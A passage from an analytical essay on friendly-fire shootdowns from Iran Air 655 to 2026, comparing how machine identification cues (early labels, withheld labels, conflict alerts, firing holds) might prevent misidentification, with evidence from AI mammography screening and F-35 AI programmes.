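On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, IFF, computers and displays. Aegis recorded its data and many of the crew's console actions on tape, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew reported.

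The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, shows that Aegis identified the aircraft as neither an airliner nor a fighter, though accounts differ on whether it identified an airliner. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The labels came from the crew, who had a standing order to class every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An operator gave the Airbus that label as it crossed the coast.

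The table compares the recordings from just before the launch with what crew members reported, either at the time or soon afterwards.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,370 feet at a range of 12 nautical miles, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Flight path | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway | Leaving its route for an attack position |
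| Type | None | F-14 |

The F-14 label came from a real signal that probably belonged to another aircraft. Intelligence had linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The ship's identification supervisor saw that code on a separate IFF display, which showed replies only from an area he had selected. He had placed this area over the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area did not move with the aircraft, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew roughly seven nautical miles. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply.

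The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large shared screens. When the tactical information coordinator, who helped manage the ship's air picture, queried the aircraft again, he received only a Mode III reply. This was some evidence against an F-14, but not proof, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too.

Wickson and the Vincennes crew both gave more weight to readings that fitted the enemy they expected. Wickson went ahead with the intercept despite a brief friendly reply, while the Vincennes crew relied on a brief reply that seemed to indicate an enemy.

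The altitude error came later. The large screens could not show changes in altitude, so the captain, Will Rogers, relied on what his crew told him. Their reports were correct until the Airbus was about 15 nautical miles away, when the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed this on without checking his own console, where a small text display would have shown a steady climb. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

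The U.S. Department of Defense report offers two explanations. One, suggested by Navy medical advisers, is "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The other is that the coordinator confused altitude with range, or read out falling ranges that listeners took for altitudes. He remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 nautical miles away, which would be consistent with such a confusion.

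Other crew members remembered 7,800 feet. One was probably recalling a figure from after the missiles struck, since the falling wreck passed through that height 33 seconds later. Three people supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have concluded this independently.

The recordings show another possible source of confusion. Aegis first gave the Airbus the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number another American ship was using. Soon afterwards, 4474 appeared in a British warship's data as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the Airbus. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no other aircraft had carried the number 4131, but that does not rule out a mistake involving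 4474. The similar speeds may also be a coincidence.

Rogers also treated the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. The Vincennes had sent warnings on a military distress frequency and a civilian one. But Fogarty thought the Airbus pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Like the Black Hawk crews, the airliner's pilots may not have answered because they had not heard a call meant for them.

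The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same climb, but two of its crew judged the aircraft to be a commercial flight. Their tactical officer did not recall hearing them report it. Their captain decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gun battle. Aboard the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label on the screen stayed the same.

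Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crowe thought the crew's errors were not critical, because the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 label. He also reasoned that an attacker could send a civilian code and that an aircraft at that height could still have attacked the ship.

Crowe was right that the correct data did not prove the aircraft was an airliner. But Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles and held back because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed F-14, so contrary evidence could delay him. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Both points support Fogarty's view. Rogers had under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and a screen that showed a steady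 climb could have removed one of his reasons for firing.

### The Patriot classification rule and the Tornado

In 2003, a computer did make the wrong identification. On the night of 22 March, a US Army Patriot battery, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, and the operators' screen showed one coming straight at them.

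The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF board's inquiry. The computer used programmed criteria, including an object's flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. These criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

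Coalition aircraft flew constantly, so even rare misclassifications mattered. If a rule catches every missile but wrongly flags one in 10,000 friendly approaches, false alarms will outnumber correct ones whenever the enemy fires fewer than one missile per 10,000 friendly approaches.

The IFF fault completed the match. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before takeoff, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The crew could use the procedures for returning without IFF only if they knew theirs had failed.

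The board concluded that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. It also counted the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled the whole transponder.

The operators queried the Tornado and received no reply. The lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for the missile symbol, so it was not separate evidence that the symbol was correct, though it could easily have seemed to be.

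Their training encouraged them to accept the symbol. The Ministry of Defence summary says Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew also had less information than usual because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. They reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no direct link to the wider picture of the airspace.

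The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting was more dangerous for them than for Wickson, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. That danger justified acting on weaker evidence than Wickson needed, and it made the accuracy of the classification rule more important.

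Central Command's investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among the causes, because they did not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The British account explains more, because a transponder fault alone would not make an aircraft look like a missile.

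The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. Commanders in northern Iraq had introduced a similar check nine years earlier, after the Black Hawk shootdown.

### Two batteries that agreed

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) describes the shootdown using press accounts of Central Command's findings. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence coordination centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also took the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

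A summary of the report that Newdick quotes describes the operators at all three posts as "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". They were all tracking the same object, but their agreement on its position did not independently confirm that it was a hostile missile, especially if both Patriot computers used similar classification criteria.

This is the clearest case of reinforcement, because each report made the others more convincing. The broad sequence is credible, but the account is second-hand and does not separate the computers' classifications from the operators' judgements, so it cannot show how much of the error began in the software. The same article also wrongly describes the Tornado, rather than the Patriot crew, as acting in self-defence.

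### USS Gettysburg and the "unknown" jets

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea as the jet was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18F, whose crew watched the missile fall into the sea before they landed, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

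The Navy published its investigation a year later. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser's IFF and the radar of an E-2D Hawkeye early-warning aircraft both malfunctioned. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the team in its combat information centre believed they were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles.

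Here the label "unknown" was not wrong, because it did not mean "missile", but it was almost useless as evidence. When a ship's IFF stops working, it receives no reply from either friendly jets or enemy missiles, so a missing reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The label would have seemed to rule out a friendly jet unless the crew knew about the fault, in which case they had reason to ignore it.

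The cruiser's crew had strong reasons to expect missiles. According to TWZ, the strike group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and had launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, within the previous few hours. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. But the crew also had good reason to expect friendly aircraft near the ship, since Newdick reports that the carrier was bringing its jets back aboard at the time. Each contact therefore needed its own identification.

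The investigation found causes beyond equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy cited too little training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the naval term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The AWACS crew over Iraq had failed in much the same way, even though they had IFF replies from the Black Hawks.

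Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders saw the danger it was too late to use it. The Aviationist reports that the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system after the incident. That sum suggests serious technical problems, but it does not show which of them, if any, misled the crew.

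### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti friendly fire, citing unnamed sources. TWZ reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three.

The pilot who fired could have misread a correct display, trusted a wrong one, or fired without a usable identification from any machine. Nobody can tell whether a machine contributed to the error until an inquiry establishes what the pilot's equipment indicated and what the pilot thought the F-15Es were. On the day of the loss, Newdick called the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 "eerily similar", but if a fighter fired, a ground battery's classification rule cannot explain the F-15E losses in the same way.

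Even less is known about the US Air Force F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the pilot was in good condition and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. Central Command added that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way.

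"Incorrect targeting" could mean that a crew mistook the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft or drone, that they identified everything correctly but aimed at the wrong object, or that a weapon intended for something else headed for the F-16 instead. Only the first would be a failure of identification, and Central Command's statement does not attribute any of them to AI.

Early official accounts can also be wrong. After the loss of Iran Air 655, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving and outside its normal air corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Fogarty's inquiry contradicted all three statements. The tapes from the Vincennes made that correction possible. Investigators of the 2026 losses would need similar recordings of what each crew's displays showed, and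 when, to determine whether a machine had any part in the mistake.

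## Ways a machine cue could stop a mistaken attack

Commanders began making changes the day after the 1994 shootdown, according to GAO, but they did not add a new machine for identifying aircraft. Planners put Black Hawk flight times in the daily order. Every aircraft needed spoken confirmation of a working Mode IV reply before it entered the zone. The helicopters got white stripes on their rotor blades and radios that could reach the fighters. New rules of engagement restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters. A colonel with no other job replaced the air commander, who had also been running two wings.

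According to Leveson and colleagues, helicopter pilots argued in October 1993 that they urgently needed to talk to the fighters by radio, but nothing changed until after the fatal shootdown.

Other reforms took longer. The Air Force recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996. It also replaced the slides pilots used to learn aircraft types. One review team studied 90 issues and made about 140 recommendations. A European Command team that returned to the operation in October 1995 made 166 more.

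Most of these measures either supplied missing information or slowed an attack. Only the stripes and the recognition training improved visual identification. Some of the measures could also make a later error more convincing. Once the schedule lists helicopter times, a Black Hawk flying at an unlisted hour looks more suspicious than it did when the schedule said only "as required". Once every crew has shown at the border that its Mode IV equipment works, a missing reply deeper in the zone seems to be stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile, although a ridge can still block the signal. The radios don't have this drawback, provided that pilots use them and do not take silence as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

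A machine cue would have to add something to these measures. Its contribution depends on its accuracy, when it appears, and what the pilot must do in response.

### A type shown before the pilot looks

A machine could display an aircraft's type as soon as its sensor has enough signal, while the pilot is still miles away. Wickson later said a Black Hawk had not crossed his mind. If he had seen a "Black Hawk" label before the pass, he could have tested that possibility while he still had a choice of speed and angle.

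An early label does the most harm when it is wrong. A pilot who reads "Hind" and then sees loaded wings will probably take the helicopter for a Hind. In experiments on the order of advice, people made worse judgments when they saw a wrong answer first.

Breast-cancer screening has tried, on a large scale, labelling images before a person reads them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" before the radiologist opened them.

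Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with no classification. Some of that difference must exist because the tagged examinations were easier, and the study could not measure reading times without AI. Still, 8,032 tagged examinations went to a group of radiologists for discussion, and 20 of those women had cancer, though a second reader who had not seen the tag may have raised some of these cases. A shorter look is harmless when the label is right, but a wrong "Hind" label over Iraq would have given a pilot a reason to shorten a look that lasted only three or four seconds.

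### A type withheld until the pilot commits

The machine could instead hide its answer until the pilot has recorded his own. Pilot and machine would then judge the aircraft separately, so their agreement would be better evidence that the identification is right, unless the same feature, such as the fuel tanks, misled both.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a version of this. The AI system passed suspicious and uncertain X-rays to a radiologist without revealing how it had classified them, with a warning to catch cancers the radiologist then missed. The paper reports that the combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. But the simulation used radiologists' earlier decisions, made without AI, so it could not show how they react when a warning contradicts them.

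That reaction is the weak point of the design. A pilot who has just called "Hind" over the radio has committed himself in front of his wingman and the AWACS, and confident people are the least likely to accept contrary advice. If the machine's answer matches his, he will become more confident whether or not the match is good evidence. The answer also arrives after the pass, too late to help him choose a better angle. A pilot in a hurry could also enter a careless guess just to see the machine's answer.

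### An alert only when sources conflict

A conflict alert appears only when the evidence disagrees, for example when the pilot enters "Hind" but the radar classifier outputs "Black Hawk", or when one IFF mode returns a friendly answer and another returns none. Displaying agreement would make the pilot more confident, and the alert avoids this while also giving the pilot fewer messages to read.

The German viewer worked this way for the examinations its AI rated most suspicious. Radiologists read them without help. If they found nothing, an alert appeared, marked the suspicious area and asked them to accept or reject it. Among the 260,739 women whose X-rays at least one radiologist read with the viewer, the results were:

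| Stage | Number of examinations |
|---|---|
| Alert shown after the radiologist found nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, 14 times the rate in the whole group, even though a radiologist had just cleared the X-rays. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, and the viewer did not increase recalls. Radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so unmeasured differences between the groups may remain, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. The counts of alerts and cancers are still good evidence that a late contradiction can change an expert's mind.

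Radiologists could accept an alert more easily because doing so just meant sending the case to colleagues for another look. Only half of the accepted alerts led to a recall. A cockpit alert could similarly prompt the pilot to wait and report, which is easier to accept than having to admit he was wrong.

A conflict alert cannot catch an error that all its sources share, such as one caused by the wing tanks, and a pilot could take the lack of an alert as confirmation. Its threshold can also go out of date. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. A conflict alert could have the same problem when the fighter moves to a region with different aircraft,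 terrain and radio traffic, and the crew might notice only that the alerts had become too frequent or had stopped.

People also ignore alerts, as the AWACS senior director did with the arrow and blinking light about the missing helicopters.

### A hold on firing while a friendly indication is unresolved

The strictest design blocks the missile, or forbids the pilot to fire it, once any source has indicated that the target is friendly. The hold stays in place, even if further interrogations get no reply, until someone finds out what caused the friendly indication.

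German cancer screening has a human version of this rule. If either radiologist finds an examination suspicious, it must go to a conference, even if the other considers it normal. The 12 sites held 54,337 of these conferences and found 2,881 cancers, about one for every 19 conferences. The programme accepts many unnecessary discussions because a missed cancer is so much worse. But its doctors have far longer to decide than a fighter pilot, whose target may be trying to escape.

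There is less military evidence. The RAF board concluded that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Patriot attack on the Tornado in 2003, so Patriot's software already gave great weight to one friendly signal. But the Tornado sent no reply, so nothing triggered a hold. A week before the shootdown, the Airborne Command Element stopped two F-15s by voice, but had to call several times before the pilots obeyed. A lock on the missile would be harder to ignore, but pilots would want an override for emergencies, and a pilot who is sure of his target may think he is in an emergency.

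### The four designs on 14 April: a thought experiment

No one can know how Wickson and May would have reacted to equipment they did not have. This thought experiment makes these assumptions:

- Both F-15s carry a radar classifier that measures the rotor, and it correctly outputs "Black Hawk". It needs to be within about nine miles of the helicopters, so it has no result at 40 miles but does have one before the visual pass.
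- The equipment stores every IFF reply, however brief, and the friendly Mode IV reply was real.
- Each pilot has to enter an identification after his pass and may enter "unknown".
- Only the Airborne Command Element can lift a hold.
- Until a cue appears, everyone behaves as they did in 1994.

| Design | One-second Mode IV reply | "Tally two" | Last Mode I query before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type shown early | No type yet, because the helicopters are too far away | Both pilots have read "Black Hawk" before their passes, so Wickson may never ask May to confirm Hinds | The label is still there, but offers nothing new |
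| Type withheld | Nothing appears | "Black Hawk" appears when Wickson enters "Hind"; May has to enter a type or "unknown" | The disagreement remains, unless Wickson has dismissed it |
| Conflict alert | An alert appears, if its designers count so short a reply | A second alert appears when Wickson enters "Hind" | No new alert, because a blank reply is consistent with a Hind |
| Hold | The hold begins | The hold continues, because seeing two helicopters does not explain the reply | The missile does not launch |

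The design that withholds the type would change the exchange between the pilots most. "Tally two" could pass for an identification because nobody required May to give one. If he had needed to enter a type, the honest answer would have been "unknown", and Wickson would have seen that he himself had no second opinion. This benefit comes from requiring May to enter a type, so it would remain even if the classifier didn't work.

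If the classifier had made the pilots' mistake and output "Hind", the early label would have strengthened Wickson's expectation, and the withheld label would have seemed to confirm his call. There would have been no conflict alert at "Tally two", only the earlier one about the Mode IV reply. The hold would have been unaffected, because the friendly reply triggered it, not the classifier.

But the hold would then have depended on a one-second signal. Engineers often filter out brief signals to reduce false alarms, and a rule that ignored replies shorter than two seconds would have prevented both the hold and the first alert. If the ridges had blocked that reply too, only a correct "Black Hawk" label from the classifier could have triggered a hold.

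Who lifts the hold also matters. If Wickson had asked the Airborne Command Element for permission to fire, that officer might have given it in good faith, because he thought the Black Hawks had landed. Wickson would have needed to ask him which aircraft sent the reply. To answer that, the officer would have had to ask the AWACS crew, who were receiving the helicopters' signals continuously from 10:26. For the same reason, a pilot should not be able to clear a hold by calling the reply an anomaly.

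### False holds, lost time and ignored alerts

How often a hold would delay a justified attack depends on how often hostile targets produce a false friendly reply. Suppose 1 in 20 do, the worst rate considered earlier, and half of the friendly helicopters with unreliable signals produce a brief reply. If 980 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, as the pilots' expectation implied, pilots following the rule would hold fire on 10 friends and 49 enemies. If they would otherwise have shot them all, the rule is worth having unless delaying an attack on one enemy does more than a fifth as much harm as killing a friendly crew. If instead 980 of the 1,000 contacts are friendly, which is closer to the real traffic over northern Iraq, pilots would hold fire on 490 friends and one enemy.

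Delaying the attack would have carried little risk on 14 April. At 130 knots, the helicopters would have covered about 11 miles during a five-minute hold, leaving them 29 miles, or more than 13 minutes' flight, short of the zone's southern edge. They could hardly have threatened the F-15s in the meantime.

In other situations, a hold could kill people. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been facing a real missile, a hold might have killed them. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) describes Kuwaiti air defences shooting down three American jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It would have been dangerous there to hold fire for several minutes on every doubtful contact. A sensible rule would base the length of the hold on how soon the target could do harm, and let a crew under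 attack defend itself.

An enemy who learned of the rule could also exploit it. Mode I had only 32 codes and no encryption, so an Iraqi crew that copied the right code could have delayed an attack. Restricting automatic holds to encrypted replies would reduce this risk, but it would also miss some friendly aircraft.

Pilots might get into the habit of ignoring conflict alerts if most were false. In the worst case above, an alert triggered by the same friendly replies would be false 49 times out of 59 if the pilots' expectation were right. The German figures are somewhat encouraging, because radiologists accepted almost half of their alerts although only 9 per cent led to a cancer diagnosis. But they saw about one alert for every 117 women, and they spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations in the alert category. Wickson fired about two minutes after his pass and could have made a check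 that long only by delaying the attack.

### Would sharing the AWACS data have been enough?

A strong objection to using AI here is that a datalink to the F-15s would have made it unnecessary. The AWACS received the helicopters' IFF replies for several minutes before the shootdown, and it already relayed its picture by datalink to commanders in Turkey. If the F-15s had received the same picture, Wickson could have seen a friendly symbol at his target's position.

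The usual objection to a machine cue is that the data were already on screens and nobody used them. The H that marked the helicopters was back on the senior director's screen by 10:24, but he gave no warning. The stored data didn't alert anyone afterwards either. The Virginian-Pilot reported that the AWACS crew first learned something might be wrong 45 minutes after the missiles were fired, when someone asked them to locate the Black Hawks.

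Sharing the relayed picture did some harm, because the crew dropped the helicopters' track at 10:21 partly to avoid misleading the commanders watching it. If the F-15s had been on the same link, Wickson would have seen a picture with no helicopters in it and had one more reason to believe the zone was empty.

The senior director, however, was supervising a whole crew, while Wickson was concentrating on one contact and had asked about it twice. Wickson was therefore much more likely to notice a friendly symbol on top of it, particularly after 10:26, when the replies became continuous. If the raw replies had been shared as well as the crew's labels, he could also have seen them after the crew deleted the track. On this evidence, direct sharing would probably have prevented the attack if it had worked as intended.

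The unused data are a reason to connect friendly signals to the decision to fire, so that somebody has to deal with them. A few lines of ordinary software, without AI, could compare a locked target's position with those of recent friendly replies and trigger an alert or a hold. AI would be more useful when no friendly signal arrives, because the aircraft's transponder has failed or a mountain blocks the path to the AWACS. From 10:11 to 10:23 the AWACS had no signal from the Black Hawks to share, but a fighter with a clear view of them might still have measured their rotors.

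### What fighter programmes have published

The closest published capability is Project Overwatch, an AI identification system for the F-35 that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 after a test flight. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) reports that the company funded the work itself, without a specific Air Force contract, and released few details. The model identifies radio and radar transmissions, not aircraft shapes, so in 1994 it would have had to recognise the Black Hawks from their radios or transponders.

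Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, cites a company spokesperson as saying that the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the AI, displayed in the same manner. This is closest to showing a type early, except that the pilot could notice for himself when the two disagreed. None of these accounts mentions an alert for disagreement or a hold on weapons, and the company's release gives no error rates.

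Lockheed Martin says it wants to shorten the time pilots take to decide, because they "don't have time to synthesize data in combat". That is a fair description of F-35 pilots facing modern air defences. But the officials in northern Iraq had designed their orders to slow an engagement while someone checked.

Trevithick also recounts a case in which F-35 pilots were right to trust their expectations over the machine. They were patrolling near NATO's eastern border after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and knew from intelligence that a particular Russian missile system was present, but the jet did not identify it as such. Their commander thought it might be operating in a mode nobody had seen before. The jet flagged the signal, and specialists updated its library. A rule that blocked the pilot whenever the machine's identification was missing or contrary would have given the wrong result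 in this case. But nobody was about to fire because of what the pilots believed, and the specialists had time to find out why the jet had not identified the system.

Other published work concerns flying the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent flying the X-62A, an experimental jet, used data from an operational sensor to make 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights. The agent could steer to a target that someone had already chosen, but the announcement does not describe it deciding whether the target was friendly.
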